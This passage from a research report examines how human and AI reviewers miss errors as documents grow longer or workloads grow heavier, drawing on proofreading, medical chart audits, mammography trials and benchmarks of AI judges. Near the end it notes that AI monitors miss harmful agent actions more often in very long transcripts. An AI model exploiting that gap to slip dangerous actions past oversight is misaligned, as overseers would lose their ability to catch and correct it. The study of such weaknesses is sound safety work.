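Reluctance to report errors can even be sensible. If the proofreader in the example wants to make as few mistakes as possible, and a miss is as bad as a false alarm, the best cutoff is 1 when half the sentences are faulty and about 2.9 when only 2% are. At 2.9, the proofreader reports only 17% of the faulty sentences. A lower cutoff would add more false alarms than it would prevent misses. But if one miss is as bad as 49 false alarms, the best cutoff with 2% faulty sentences goes back to 1. An organization that wants its reviewers to catch rare but serious errors therefore has to make it clear that false alarms are acceptable.

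Ahr divided the students into six groups that saw different numbers of errors, to test whether proofreaders also miss more when errors are rare.

| Errors per five pages | Recall, pages 1–10 | False alarms per student, pages 1–10 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 71% | 5.0 |
| 9 | 73% | 3.7 |
| 15 | 78% | 3.4 |
| 30 | 86% | 6.4 |
| 60 | 85% | 4.8 |
| 120 | 79% | 5.2 |

Recall rose with the number of errors up to 30 per five pages, then leveled off or fell slightly. Ahr suggested that people who keep finding errors expect to find more and notice them more readily.

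The result is weaker than it looks, because each group had its own set of errors and some sets may have been harder. The group with 15 errors per five pages found 87% of the errors in the first five pages but 70% in the next five, though the students and the error density were the same. For the last five pages, Ahr reassigned the students to versions with 6, 30 or 120 errors, and they found 75%, 74% and 80% of them, a difference that could be due to chance. Reluctance to mark errors doesn't fit the table well either, since it should have led to fewer false alarms when errors were rare.

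The false alarms show why checking nearly clean work is discouraging. Over the first ten pages, students in the group whose text had the lowest error density marked an average of about 8.5 real errors and 5 false ones each, so more than a third of their marks were wrong. In the highest-density group, fewer than 3% of marks were wrong.

People may therefore have caught a larger share of the errors in Shafto's passages, which had an error about every 15 words, than they would in ordinary work. The same may be true of Baum's defect-filled code. This problem is separate from length, because a long document can have as many errors per page as a short one.

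### Is a long document like a watch?

Reading a long, nearly clean document is like watching Mackworth's clock in that both are monotonous and offer little to find. But a misspelled word stays on the page, whereas the clock's double step lasted only a moment. This difference matters because Broadbent, reviewing the evidence in 1971, concluded that detections don't decline when signals remain visible.

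Readers also set their own pace, and they can stop, reread or search for an earlier passage. A clock watcher whose mind wanders for ten seconds can't go back to see what they missed, but a proofreader who notices the same lapse can reread the paragraph.

This protection only works if the reader goes back and rereads. Someone who reads a document once, without noticing that their attention has drifted, won't return to the line they skimmed. Ahr's students read in roughly this way, and their recall barely fell over 15 pages, though they probably didn't read for long enough to test what happens after the first half hour. A trial with radiologists reading batches of mammograms, where the images stay in view and cancers are rare, comes closer to testing that.

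Even if Mackworth's result applied fully to reading, the effect would be moderate. Average detection over the two hours was 76%, eight points below the first half hour. In the search model with c = 10, a reviewer loses the same eight points by spending eight minutes per 100 lines instead of ten. Reviewing a long change at a fifth of the usual time per line, as Baum's participants did, would reduce detection much more than the vigilance decrement.

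The comparison with keeping watch fits better when a person supervises an AI agent live, ready to step in if it does something dangerous. Dangerous actions may be rare and over quickly, and the agent sets the pace. A person who reads the transcript afterwards can slow down and reread, but the agent has already acted.

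## Chart audits and medical reading under workload

A patient's chart records past events, so the person checking it can stop, reread and search, much as a proofreader can. Abstraction means searching a chart for set items of information and entering them on a form. Zozus, Pieper and colleagues (2015) point out in *Factors Affecting Accuracy of Data Abstracted from Medical Records* that abstractors usually have to categorize, interpret, summarize and calculate as well as copy.

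Researchers can measure how often abstractors make errors by having a second person abstract the same chart without seeing the first person's answers. *Measuring and controlling medical record abstraction (MRA) error rates* (Garza, Williams and colleagues, 2022) describes this method in a study of about 1,800 newborns with opioid withdrawal at 30 American sites. For 215 of the infants, software compared the two sets of answers and listed 2,394 discrepancies. The abstractors and coordinating center staff then rechecked the charts and found that the first abstractor had made an error in 573 of the discrepancies. Counting every discrepancy as an error would have given about four times as many errors. The method can still miss an error if both abstractors overlook the same note, because the software then finds no discrepancy.

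The 573 errors are about 1.2% of all fields on the forms, or 3.0% of the fields that contained anything. Neither figure measures what share of the important facts the abstractors missed. Suppose a form asks about 300 possible complications and the patient had six. An abstractor who records three of the six and leaves every other field blank has an error rate of 1% and a recall of 50%.

Medical record abstraction is much more error-prone than other ways of getting clinical data into a database. *Error Rates of Data Processing Methods in Clinical Research* (Garza, Williams and colleagues, 2023) pooled results from papers published between 1978 and 2008.

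| Method | Pooled error rate per field | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Chart abstraction | 6.57% | 5.51–7.72% |
| Optical scanning of forms | 0.74% | 0.21–1.60% |
| One person typing in the data | 0.29% | 0.24–0.35% |
| Two people typing in the data independently | 0.14% | 0.08–0.20% |

Abstracting a value is harder than typing it, because an abstractor has to find the value and decide whether it is the right one, while a typist copies one that someone has already found. Error rates for abstraction ranged from 0.7% to 28%, and the papers had too little detail about their methods for Garza and colleagues to explain the range. Differences in how researchers count errors and fields can change a rate by a factor of two or more.

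### What experts blame

Zozus and colleagues collected 292 factors that published articles had linked to the accuracy of abstraction. They then asked 38 experienced abstractors, over several rounds, how much they agreed that each of the leading factors mattered. The many factors the abstractors blamed included time pressure, interruptions, poor training, and missing or contradictory information in the chart.

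Raters gave "high volume of data in medical records" an average of 3.1 on a scale from 1 to 5, where 3 is neutral. Their answers varied so much that Zozus and colleagues dropped the factor from the final list.

These ratings are opinions, and abstractors may never learn which items they missed. Zozus and colleagues found only a few studies, from 1977 and 1989, that tested any of the factors. The 1977 studies, by the Institute of Medicine, found that people abstracting records for billing had trouble choosing the primary diagnosis when a patient had several. The experts, however, rated multiple diagnoses below neutral as a cause of error. Both findings could be right, since choosing a primary diagnosis may matter more for billing than for research.

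Few studies seem to relate abstraction errors to the length of the record or to the number of charts someone has reviewed. The newborn study allows a partial comparison because its form had 312 fields for infants who received drug treatment and 172 for the others. Abstractors made errors in 2.6% of the filled fields on the long form and 3.6% on the short one, a difference that was not statistically significant after adjusting for clustering. A form nearly twice as long therefore didn't lead to more errors per item. But this compares the lengths of forms, not charts, and an abstractor may have to read a very long chart to fill in a short form.

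### Training and repeated checks

The newborn study also trained its abstractors and kept checking their work. Each site had to abstract its first three cases twice, and then one more case out of every 25. Sites paused data collection during each check. A site with an error rate above the study's limit of about 5% had to check three more cases, and if it failed again, its abstractors went back for training.

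The error rate in filled fields fell by about half a percentage point with each successive check, which suggests that abstractors improved with practice and feedback. But only sites with many cases reached the later checks, and those sites may have been better from the start. The trend is also based on just seven averages.

*Comparing Medical Record Abstraction (MRA) Error Rates in an Observational Study* (Garza, Williams and colleagues, 2023), by the same group, compares the study's error rate with the pooled 6.6% from the older literature. The study's rate was between 1.0% and 2.6%, depending on whether blank fields counted. The training and checks probably helped, but nobody knows how much of the gap they explain, because the older studies covered different patients and items.

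### Twenty minutes per chart

Many hospitals use the Global Trigger Tool to estimate how often medical care harms their patients. *IHI Global Trigger Tool for Measuring Adverse Events* (Griffin and Resar, 2009) describes the method for the Institute for Healthcare Improvement. Two reviewers, often nurses, separately search a patient's record for "triggers", which are clues that something may have gone wrong. One trigger is a test result showing that the patient's blood clots far too slowly. A reviewer who sees it looks for evidence of bleeding and counts an adverse event if they find it. A doctor then checks the reviewers' conclusions.

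Reviewers spend at most 20 minutes on each record, regardless of its size. The limit is meant to keep the sample random, not to prevent fatigue. In early tests, reviewers tended to choose the smaller, easier records, which belonged to patients with short stays. With the limit, a large record takes no longer to review than a small one, so reviewers have less reason to avoid it.

Griffin and Resar concede that 20 minutes is too short to review a large record adequately and that reviewers will probably miss some events. They accept this because the tool is meant to track a hospital's rate of harm over time, for which a consistent sample is enough.

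The time limit makes this a real example of the reviewer with a fixed hour. If c is 10 minutes per 100 pages, then under the search formula a reviewer with 20 minutes finds 86% of the adverse events in a 100-page record, 63% in a 200-page record and 33% in a 500-page record. The actual drop is probably less steep, because reviewers start with the most useful sections, such as the discharge summary, and look at other parts only if they have time.

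Even so, the tool is likely to undercount harm to patients with long stays, who have had the most opportunity to be harmed. It could also make a hospital's care seem to have become safer when it hasn't. If the hospital's records grew from 100 pages to 200 because new software copied old notes forward, the formula predicts that its measured rate of harm would fall by about a quarter.

A direct test of the time limit would give reviewers different amounts of time with the same records. The nearest comparison, *Estimating the Frequency of Inpatient Adverse Events*, used two review tools on two groups of 100 patients. Reviewers found 1 adverse event with one tool, at a median of 19 minutes per chart, and 30 with the other, at a median of 29 minutes. Ten extra minutes can't plausibly explain a thirtyfold difference, so most of it must come from the tools or the patients. Published rates of adverse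 events have differed with the approach used, according to *Standard Elements in Studies of Adverse Events and Medical Error (SESAME)* (Griffey, Adler and colleagues, 2026), a guideline for reporting this kind of research.

Results from different hospitals don't settle the question either. Eggenschwiler, Rutjes and colleagues (2022), in *Variation in detected adverse events using trigger tools*, combined 54 studies and found an average of 30 adverse events per 100 admissions. Results varied so much that a new study could plausibly find anywhere from 5 to 165. They tested nine possible explanations for the variation, including patients' age and reviewers' training, but not review time. It's also unclear how many events reviewers miss in 20 minutes, because there is no true gold standard to compare their findings with, as the New Zealand evidence review *The Global Trigger Tool* notes.

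### Screening abstracts

Systematic reviews, which gather all the studies on a question, offer a better standard for checking reviewers' decisions. Researchers start with thousands of search results. Two people independently read each abstract and decide whether the study might belong in the review, and if either says yes, the team reads the full article. The final list of included studies then shows which of the earlier decisions were wrong.

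Wang, Nayfeh and colleagues (2020), in *Error rates of human reviewers during abstract screening in systematic reviews*, examined 25 reviews from one American center, with 139,467 search results. Individual screeners made the wrong decision 10.8% of the time. Average error rates ranged from 5.8% to 21.1% across medical topics.

The 10.8% error rate counts wrong inclusions as well as wrong exclusions, so it is not the share of relevant studies that screeners missed. Other figures that Wang and colleagues report imply that most of the errors were wrong inclusions. Only about 5.5% of the search results belonged in the reviews, and at most one of the two screeners can have rejected each of these, because a study that both rejected would not have reached the final list. Wrong exclusions therefore make up at most about 2.7% of all decisions, and wrong inclusions at least 8%. Many of the wrong inclusions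 were probably sensible, since an abstract often leaves out a detail that the screener needs, and passing the study on is the cautious choice.

The error rate leaves out studies that both screeners wrongly rejected, so the standard is good for counting false alarms but less good for counting misses.

Screening also involves a heavy workload made up of very short items. The average review had almost 5,600 abstracts, which would take one person about 84 hours at the usual 0.9 minutes each. Wang and colleagues reported errors by topic and type of question, but not by how many abstracts a person had already read.

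### Reading order in breast screening

Medical imaging provides better evidence about load, because computers record when readers make each decision, and later tests show which patients had the disease. In England, two specialists separately examine each woman's mammograms, a set of four X-ray images, and decide whether to call her back for further tests. Screening programs call this "recall", but elsewhere in this report the word means the share of defects found. The specialists read the images in batches, and fewer than one woman in a hundred turns out to have cancer. The plan for a trial in these clinics, *Changing case Order to Optimise patterns of Performance in mammography Screening (CO-OPS)*, describes the work as "highly skilled, pressurised, repetitive and frequently intellectually unchallenging".

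Those conditions seem likely to produce a vigilance decrement. *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings* (Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues, 2016) tested a simple way to counter it. Normally both readers go through a batch in the same order, so if their attention fades, both are at their worst for the same women. If one of them reads in the reverse order, the women at each end of the batch have at least one fresh reader.

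The trial ran for a year at each of 46 screening centers and included 360 readers and 1,194,147 women. Just before a reader opened a batch, software randomly assigned it to one of four arrangements: both readers going forward, both going backward, or the two going in opposite directions, with either one going forward. Because some same-order batches also ran backward, readers couldn't tell whether a batch was in the same-order or opposite-order group. The median batch had 35 women.

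| Outcome | Opposite order | Same order | Difference in percentage points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women with cancer detected | 0.88% | 0.87% | 0.01 (−0.02 to 0.04) |
| Women called back | 4.14% | 4.17% | −0.03 (−0.10 to 0.04) |
| Women on whom the readers disagreed | 3.43% | 3.48% | −0.05 (−0.11 to 0.02) |

Changing the order made no detectable difference. The researchers designed the trial to detect one extra cancer per 2,000 women, or 0.05 percentage points, and the confidence interval excludes a gain that large. One flaw was that readers didn't follow the assigned order for 13% of the women in the opposite-order group. Another was that the second reader could see the first reader's decision at most centers, but the result was the same at the 16 centers that hid it.

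This could mean that the readers' attention didn't fade, or that it faded and the new order didn't help. In an unplanned analysis, Taylor-Phillips and colleagues therefore also looked at how the first reader's results changed over the course of a batch. The odds of detecting a cancer were almost the same for the 40th woman as for the first (odds ratio 0.987, confidence interval 0.929 to 1.048). Cancers found per woman is a finding density, so it tracks recall (the share of cancers that are found) only if cancer is equally common throughout the batch. That is a reasonable assumption here, especially because half of the readings ran in reverse.

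Over the same 40 women, the share the reader wanted to call back fell from 6.4% to 4.6%. Readers therefore raised fewer false alarms as they went on, but did not find measurably fewer cancers.

However, a batch of 40 takes only 20 to 30 minutes, and most of the decline in Mackworth's experiment came after the first half hour. The trial also allows a rough comparison over a whole day. With both groups combined, the cancer detection rate was 0.85% whether both readers were on their first batch of the day or both were on a later one. But the median reader did only two batches a day, so this is weak evidence about overload.

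### Two hours without a break

Readers often go straight from one batch to the next. In *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024) went back to the trial's data and joined such batches into longer sessions, which ended when a reader made no decision for 20 minutes. Three years of follow-up also added 2,046 women with cancers that screening had not detected to the 8,761 whose cancers it had detected.

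| Women read since the last break | Called back | Mean seconds per woman | Cancer detection relative to the start (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of session | 4.66% | 74 | 100% |
| 100 | 3.69% | 61 | 96% (89–102%) |
| 200 | 3.24% | 55 | 92% (79–103%) |

The researchers concluded that vigilance did not decline significantly over as many as 200 women, a workload that takes most readers more than two hours. But in the last column, the estimated odds of detecting a cancer are multiplied by 0.998 for every five additional women (confidence interval 0.994 to 1.0008). Over 200 women, the odds would fall by about 8%, and the data are compatible with anything from a 21% fall to a 3% rise. The claim that detection holds up for two hours is therefore less certain than the drop in false alarms, which is well established.

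A Norwegian study of 610,104 women found that detection fell by 5% over the first 100 cases and false alarms fell by 19%. The English researchers contrast this with their own result, but their estimate implies a similar fall in detection, of 4%, over the same number of cases. The main difference may be that only the Norwegian fall in detection was statistically significant.

Readers may set a higher cutoff for calling a woman back, which could help explain both results. A higher cutoff reduces false alarms but could lead readers to miss a few cancers. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues think English readers start with such a low cutoff that raising it mostly spares women with minimal signs of disease from being called back.

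English readers also speed up, spending a quarter less time on each case by the 200th woman. The search formula predicts that a reader who finds 80% of cancers at 74 seconds per case will find 70% at 55 seconds, a relative fall of about 12%. The English data can't rule out a fall of that size. But the formula may overstate the loss, because experts can often tell at a glance that an image contains something abnormal. In the Norwegian study, faster reading accounted for only 17% of the fall in detection.

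The readers chose when to stop, which limits what the result shows about workload. If readers take a break when they feel their concentration slipping, those who reach the 150th case in a session will tend to be the ones who still feel fresh. The team found that call-backs and reading times fell in sessions of every length, so the pattern doesn't come from mixing fast readers with slow ones. But that doesn't show how well a reader would do at the 150th case if required to continue.

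### Limits on continuous reading

According to Taylor-Phillips and colleagues, the rules for England's cervical screening program call for laboratory staff to take a break every 10 to 15 minutes when checking smears for abnormal cells. European rules call for airport baggage screeners to take one every 20 to 30 minutes. The researchers argue that such rules rest largely on laboratory experiments, in which participants usually can't control the pace and know that no real patient or passenger is at risk.

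For mammograms, frequent breaks might do some harm. Readers call back about 5% of women at the start of a working day and 4.7% after a shorter break, and in both cases the rate falls as they keep reading. In *Fatigue and performance in interpreting breast screening mammograms*, Taylor-Phillips, Clarke and colleagues (2012) had already seen more call-backs in the first ten cases after a break, among seven readers at one center. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues therefore recommend letting breast screeners choose their own breaks and work without interruption. This advice is reasonable for mammograms, but it doesn't show that the cervical screening rule is wrong, because reading smears is a different task and the researchers warn against assuming that other tasks will show the same improvement.

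Pace may matter more than time on task. The 2024 article describes a study of 22 baggage screeners who looked for simulated threats at an international airport. Their performance showed little sign of declining over time when bags arrived at a low or moderate rate, but it did decline when the rate was high. With so few people this is only suggestive, but it fits the idea that people keep up their performance by slowing down or pausing when they need to, which they can't do when the queue moves too fast. A code reviewer whose queue has doubled may be in a similar position.

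### From images to documents

A session of 200 mammograms is a heavy workload made up of short items, like a long queue of small code changes. It tests the effect of reading for a long time, but not of reading longer items. Each woman's images are a separate case, so the reader doesn't have to remember the 12th woman to judge the 190th. The trial therefore provides no evidence about delocalized defects in a long chart.

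The readers were also unusual in that they had to examine at least 5,000 women's mammograms a year and regularly audit their own results, and they knew that a missed cancer could be fatal. Document reviewers often have less practice and may never learn what they missed.

The trial shows that rare targets and repetitive work aren't enough to cause a steep decline within half an hour, at least when trained people set their own pace and the material stays in front of them. Document reviewers can have both advantages. The change in false alarms may also carry over to document review. If it does, a reviewer who flags fewer problems late in the day isn't necessarily missing more of them.

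*Two-epoch cross-sectional case record review protocol comparing quality of care* (Bion, Aldridge and colleagues, 2017) describes a planned study of weekend care at 20 English hospital trusts. Eighty doctors would each review 60 records, covering only the first seven days of each hospital stay. They would see the records in random order so that learning and fatigue couldn't bias the comparison between weekends and weekdays. Because the order is random, researchers could also compare the errors that doctors find in their first ten records and their last ten. They could then repeat the reviews with complete records to test whether doctors find fewer of the errors from the first week when they have more pages to read.

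## How AI evaluators perform on longer texts and transcripts

Fatigue doesn't affect a language model that checks 60 patient records in 60 separate requests, because each request starts afresh. Length becomes a concern when a single request contains more material, such as a whole report instead of one page, or the full transcript of an agent's work instead of one step.

Models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In English, 1,000 tokens is about 750 words. A model's context window is the largest number of tokens it can handle at once, including the ones it writes.

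Some texts are too long for an AI evaluator to process at once. Most automatic tools for scoring translations can take only 512 tokens, counting the original and the translation together. *Quality Estimation Reranking for Document-Level Translation* (2025) found that these tools performed steadily up to 256 tokens of original text and then got worse rapidly. Texts rarely exceed the limits of large language models. By 2025, some of these models could take a million tokens or more, enough for several long novels.

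A model may use some parts of a text less reliably than others even when the whole text fits in its context window. Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) tested 18 models by hiding a sentence in a text and asking a question that only this sentence answered. The question and the hidden sentence stayed the same while the surrounding text grew. Models that answered well with a short text did worse with a long one, especially when the question and the sentence had little wording or meaning in common. In another test, models answered questions about a user's past chats, either from the relevant parts alone (about 300 tokens) or from the full history (about 113,000). Every model did better with the short version. Letting models reason before answering improved results with both versions but didn't close the gap.

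Chroma has a commercial interest in this result because it works on retrieval, the practice of picking out relevant passages so that a model gets less text. Its tests also differ from evaluation because each question specified what to look for, while an evaluator usually has to find errors without knowing what or how many they are. Some of the decline also came from caution. Claude models often replied that the chat history didn't contain the answer when it did, much like a proofreader who doesn't report an error they're unsure about.

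### A preference for longer answers

The claim that AI evaluators handle length badly may mean either that they grade an answer higher because it is longer or that they miss a larger share of the errors in long answers.

An evaluator that misses errors in long answers can seem to prefer length. Suppose it subtracts a point for every error it finds, and it finds all five errors in a short answer but only four of the ten in a long one. The long answer gets the better grade, although the evaluator gives no credit for length.

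*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) called the preference for longer answers "verbosity bias". It tested whether models acting as judges would rate a needlessly lengthened answer above the original. All sometimes did, though GPT-4 did so much less often than the others.

AI evaluators' preference for longer answers now seems to be small in at least one common test. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) had 21 models, including some of the strongest available in April 2026, choose between pairs of answers, and measured how their choices correlated with the difference in length. The correlation was below 0.011 for every model, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

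This result may not apply to long documents, because the answers came from MT-Bench, a test set whose answers average only 194 tokens, according to *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026). Norman and colleagues also used only one set of grading instructions and switched off the reasoning that some of the models normally do before answering. In addition, the correlation doesn't separate the effect of length from that of quality. Longer answers are often better because they cover more, so an unbiased judge would choose them somewhat more often. A correlation near zero could therefore hide a slight preference for short answers.

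Adding filler to answers helps separate the effect of length from that of quality. *Judging the Judges* (2026) compared answers with expanded versions of the same answers. Three judges, including Llama, preferred the longer version, with bias scores of +0.24 to +0.44, where zero means no preference. Claude slightly preferred the shorter version (−0.12), and GPT-4o was close to neutral (−0.04). When the shorter answer was missing its ending, every judge chose the complete one at least 88% of the time. Whether a judge rewards padding therefore depends on the model, so anyone who relies on a judge should test that particular model.

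Long reports can also earn credit for covering a lot without answering the question. Chen and colleagues describe a user who asked how to simulate an electric field in a chemistry program when the orientation of the molecule was uncertain. The answer was about 12,000 tokens long, but most of it was general background and only a few sentences dealt with orientation. The model Qwen3-Max scored it 9.26, while the human score was 5.87. Chen and colleagues chose this one case to illustrate a failure, so it doesn't show how often AI judges make this mistake.

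### The same translations at three lengths

*Same evaluation, more tokens* (Domhan and Zhu, 2025) tested whether models miss more errors in longer texts by having them check the same translations in small and large portions. It used English-to-German, English-to-Spanish and Japanese-to-Chinese translations from WMT, an annual machine translation competition. Human experts had already marked the errors and labeled each by type and severity (minor, major or critical). A translation's score is the sum of its errors, with severe ones weighted more heavily.

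Domhan and Zhu had models mark the errors in translations, first in single segments of one or a few sentences, then in whole documents, and then in bundles of five randomly chosen documents. The average lengths, counting original and translation together, were 103, 507 and 2,713 tokens. The sentences and their errors were the same each time, so harder errors couldn't explain any drop in performance on longer texts. None of the studies of human reviewers controlled for error difficulty this well.

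The models marked significantly fewer errors in the longer texts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's reply averaged about 300 tokens when it checked a whole document at once, compared with a total of about 1,000 when it checked the same document segment by segment. These replies consist almost entirely of the errors found and explanations of them, so the model reported roughly a third as much when it checked the whole document at once.

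Two of the three models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku, also became worse at ranking translation systems, measured by the share of system pairs they put in the same order as the human experts did. This suggests that they missed a larger share of errors in some systems' work than in others', because a model that missed the same share in every system's work would still rank the systems correctly.

Going from a segment to its whole document makes one item longer, while bundling five unrelated documents adds to the evaluator's load. Evaluators already marked fewer errors when given single documents instead of segments, so load can't be the only cause of the decline.

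A lower count doesn't prove lower recall, though, because some of the errors marked in isolated segments may have been false alarms. For example, a pronoun can look wrong without the sentence before it. One of the remedies Domhan and Zhu tried helps to rule out this explanation.

### Matched examples, single sentences and fine-tuning

The original instructions included three worked examples, each about as long as a single segment. A model might copy the length of these examples and stop after a few errors, however long the text, so Domhan and Zhu replaced them with five examples about as long as the text to be checked. The models marked only slightly more errors in long texts, and their ranking accuracy still fell significantly.

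The second remedy worked much better. The model got the full original and translation but marked errors in only one sentence per request. The number of errors marked became much more stable across the three lengths, particularly for GPT-4o, and so did ranking accuracy. In long documents, the marks overlapped more with the experts' marks. The overlap measure penalizes false alarms as well as misses, so many of the additional marks must have been real errors. And because the model still received the whole document, the errors it had missed before can't just have been passages that looked wrong in isolation but were correct in context.

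At the shortest length, GPT-4o with this method ranked 86.5% of pairs of systems correctly, close to the 86.9% of the best competition entry. But a bundle of five documents has about 25 segments, so checking it takes at least 25 requests that each include the whole bundle. The model therefore reads about 68,000 tokens instead of 2,700, although providers can reduce the processing by storing the part that every request shares. Like checking a report claim by claim, the method also can't penalize missing content. If the translator left out an entire sentence, no request will cover it.

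For the third remedy, Domhan and Zhu fine-tuned GPT-4o, or trained it further, on 43,307 examples with experts' marks from the previous year's competition. About 82% were single segments and only 3% were bundles of five documents. The fine-tuned model marked a more consistent number of errors across lengths, and its ranking accuracy stayed high. The improvement extended to Spanish and Chinese translations, although English to German was the only translation direction in both the training and the test.

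The fine-tuned model ranked the systems well even though it marked fewer errors in segments and single documents than the other methods did, so ranking may not require finding every error. Good ranking accuracy is therefore less reassuring for someone who wants to correct a translation and needs to find all its errors.

Asking models to explain each error improved ranking for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku, but their accuracy still declined as texts got longer. Asking for an overall quality score helped only when the model judged one sentence at a time. Domhan and Zhu recommend fine-tuning where possible and the single-sentence method otherwise.

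The three models in the study date from late 2024, and some language pairs were exceptions to the overall trends. The study also didn't separately test errors that depend on distant parts of a document, such as a term translated differently on different pages. The single-sentence method gives the model the information it needs to catch such an error, but the model may still miss it.

### Planted errors in longer answers

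In *Long-form RewardBench*, Huang, He and colleagues (2026) planted errors in answers of different lengths to test reward models. These models score answers, often to guide the training of another model. The researchers had a model answer 100 requests at eight lengths, from 1,000 to 8,000 tokens. They then made two copies of each answer, adding false or harmful statements to one and similar but sound statements in the same places in the other. The reward model had to prefer the sound copy.

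GPT-4o was fairly accurate on answers of 1,000 to 2,000 tokens and generally got worse as they grew longer. It also did worse when the error was in the middle of the answer than near the beginning or end. The other evaluator, a small Skywork classifier that produces a score without writing any text, was less affected by length, but it was better at detecting errors toward the end.

This comparison covers only two models, but it shows that accuracy doesn't have to fall much with length. However, choosing a classifier to avoid the length problem can mean losing accuracy on mathematical reasoning. In the main part of the benchmark, most classifiers were right about 70% of the time on mathematical reasoning, while the best model that wrote out its judgments exceeded 90%.

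### The first error in an agent's transcript

An agent's transcript is harder to check than a set of sentences, because whether a step was right may depend on what happened several steps earlier. *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Ye and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,000 transcripts of agents answering questions, researching on the web, using software tools and dealing with customers. For each transcript, two human experts separately labeled every step as correct, neutral or wrong. They agreed on 89.1% of the 8,509 steps.

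Twenty models then labeled the same steps. Fan and colleagues measured how often each model agreed with the experts on a step, and how often it identified the same first wrong step in a transcript. If the experts found no wrong steps, the model had to find none either. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash with reasoning switched on, agreed with the experts on 81.6% of steps and matched them on the first wrong step in 65.8% of transcripts.

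In the longest quarter of transcripts in each category, accuracy on single steps was 3.8 to 13.5 percentage points lower, depending on the model, and accuracy in finding the first error was 10.8 to 21.7 points lower. Finding the first error matters most for stopping an agent before it deletes a file or sends a wrong email.

Performance at finding the first error fell more, possibly because an evaluator must label that step wrong without calling any earlier step wrong. If it judges each step correctly 95% of the time, independently, it gets the first 4 steps all right 81% of the time and the first 16 all right only 44% of the time. Even an evaluator that judged single steps equally well at any length would therefore have trouble finding a late first error. Fan and colleagues say that transcript length doesn't influence the first-error measure, but this is true only in the sense that each transcript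 counts once.

In three of the four categories, agents that failed took more steps than agents that succeeded. In the web research tasks, failed transcripts averaged 7.8 steps and successful ones 4.0. About 63% of the steps in the failed transcripts were wrong, compared with 12% in the successful ones. The evaluators tended to label too many steps as correct, so they would do worse on failed transcripts at any length. For example, an evaluator that correctly labels 95% of correct steps and 60% of wrong ones would be right on about 91% of steps in the successful transcripts and 73% in the failed ones.

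AI evaluators did worse on long transcripts, but length may have caused only part of the drop. To isolate the effect of length, researchers would have to add harmless steps to the same transcript. Few of these transcripts were long. Even in the customer service tasks, which took the most steps, only about a fifth of transcripts had 16 or more.

Without reasoning, Gemini 3 Flash did substantially worse on long transcripts than on short ones, but with reasoning its performance stayed relatively stable. Both tests used the same transcripts, so harder tasks alone can't explain the difference, though reasoning may help with difficulty as well as length.

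Several frontier models released in 2026 have missed harmful actions more often in very long transcripts when monitoring agents for dangerous behavior. The effect of length varies by model.

### Long reports without a consistent length effect

Chen and colleagues built LongJudgeBench because most earlier tests of AI judges used answers of a few hundred tokens. Its answers average about 9,250 tokens and include research reports, scientific surveys, creative writing, long chains of reasoning and medical reviews. Averaged across models and types of instructions, the judges' verdicts matched those of human experts 56% of the time, and the best combination of model and instructions reached 67%. Random guessing between two answers would match about half the time.

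The main test has no short texts for comparison, so these low scores don't show that length makes judges worse. Judging creative writing is partly a matter of taste, and judging a medical review takes specialist knowledge, so an AI judge might do just as badly on two pages of either.

In a second analysis, Chen and colleagues divided each of the six datasets into quarters by length and measured the accuracy of four strong models on each quarter. The models received no grading criteria or reference answers.

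| Material | Accuracy as length increased |
|---|---|
| Research reports with their original layout | Generally fell |
| Scientific surveys | Generally fell |
| Long chains of reasoning | Generally fell |
| Research reports in plain text | Highest around the second quarter |
| Creative writing | No fall, and some models improved |
| Medical reviews | No clear pattern |

Each quarter contained different texts, so the three declines could have causes other than length. Longer chains of reasoning, for example, probably come from harder problems. The lack of a pattern is also only weak evidence that length has no effect. The medical dataset has 180 comparisons, or 45 in each quarter, so two quarters could easily differ by ten percentage points by chance.

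The order of the answers could strongly affect AI judges' verdicts, whatever the answers' length. When Chen and colleagues swapped the two pieces of creative writing in each pair, the eight judges gave inconsistent verdicts in 11% to 79% of pairs, depending largely on the model, and GPT-4o-mini was the least consistent. A judge that mostly picks the answer in a particular position is already inaccurate, so longer texts can't reduce its accuracy much.

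Length also seems to matter more for some kinds of code than others. *Robustness and Reasoning Fidelity of Large Language Models* (2026) tested models on questions about long programs. Frontier models' performance stayed relatively stable on Java between 32,000 and 128,000 tokens but was fragile on COBOL, an older language. The models weren't looking for defects, but the result suggests that no single token limit is safe for all material.

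### Position and distraction

People reviewing code missed more defects in the last file, but models have no common weak position. GPT-4o did worst with errors in the middle of an answer, while the Skywork classifier did best toward the end. Chroma tried 11 positions for its hidden sentence and found no notable difference. But when models had to copy a long run of repeated words containing one odd word, they placed the odd word correctly more often if it was near the start. A model that is weak in the middle would have lower recall on long texts because more of the text is in the middle, but this can't explain lower recall in every model.

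Distraction is another possible cause. In Chroma's tests, a single sentence that resembled the right answer lowered performance, and four lowered it further. One question was about the best writing advice from a college classmate, and a distracting sentence contained advice from a college professor. These sentences lowered performance more in longer texts. A long report has many near matches, such as similar figures for different years.

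However, distraction doesn't explain Domhan and Zhu's result very well. Their single-sentence method left all the surrounding text in place but reduced how much the models had to check in each reply, and the models marked about as many errors in long texts as in short ones. But their longest texts averaged only 2,713 tokens, and distraction may matter more in a text forty times that length.

### Training on short texts

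Models may also report too few errors because they have mostly learned to give short replies. Domhan and Zhu found that 99% of replies in ordinary conversations with chat systems were shorter than 516 tokens, while a full list of the errors in one document took about 1,000 tokens. Fine-tuning made the number of errors marked more consistent, which suggests that the model could find errors in long texts but had not learned to report them all.

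Huang and colleagues tested the effect of training-answer length more directly by training evaluators on answers from four length groups and testing them on long answers. Evaluators that write out their judgments tended to do better after training on longer answers, but length made little difference to classifiers. An AI judge labeled most of the benchmark, so the results partly measure agreement with another model. The planted-error test doesn't have this weakness, because the researchers knew which copy contained the error.

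Lack of training could also explain the results on COBOL, if models have learned from much less COBOL than Java. But more training won't necessarily fix every problem with length, and it had little effect on the one that *Reasoning Shift* (Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev, 2026) describes.

### Less reasoning about the same problem

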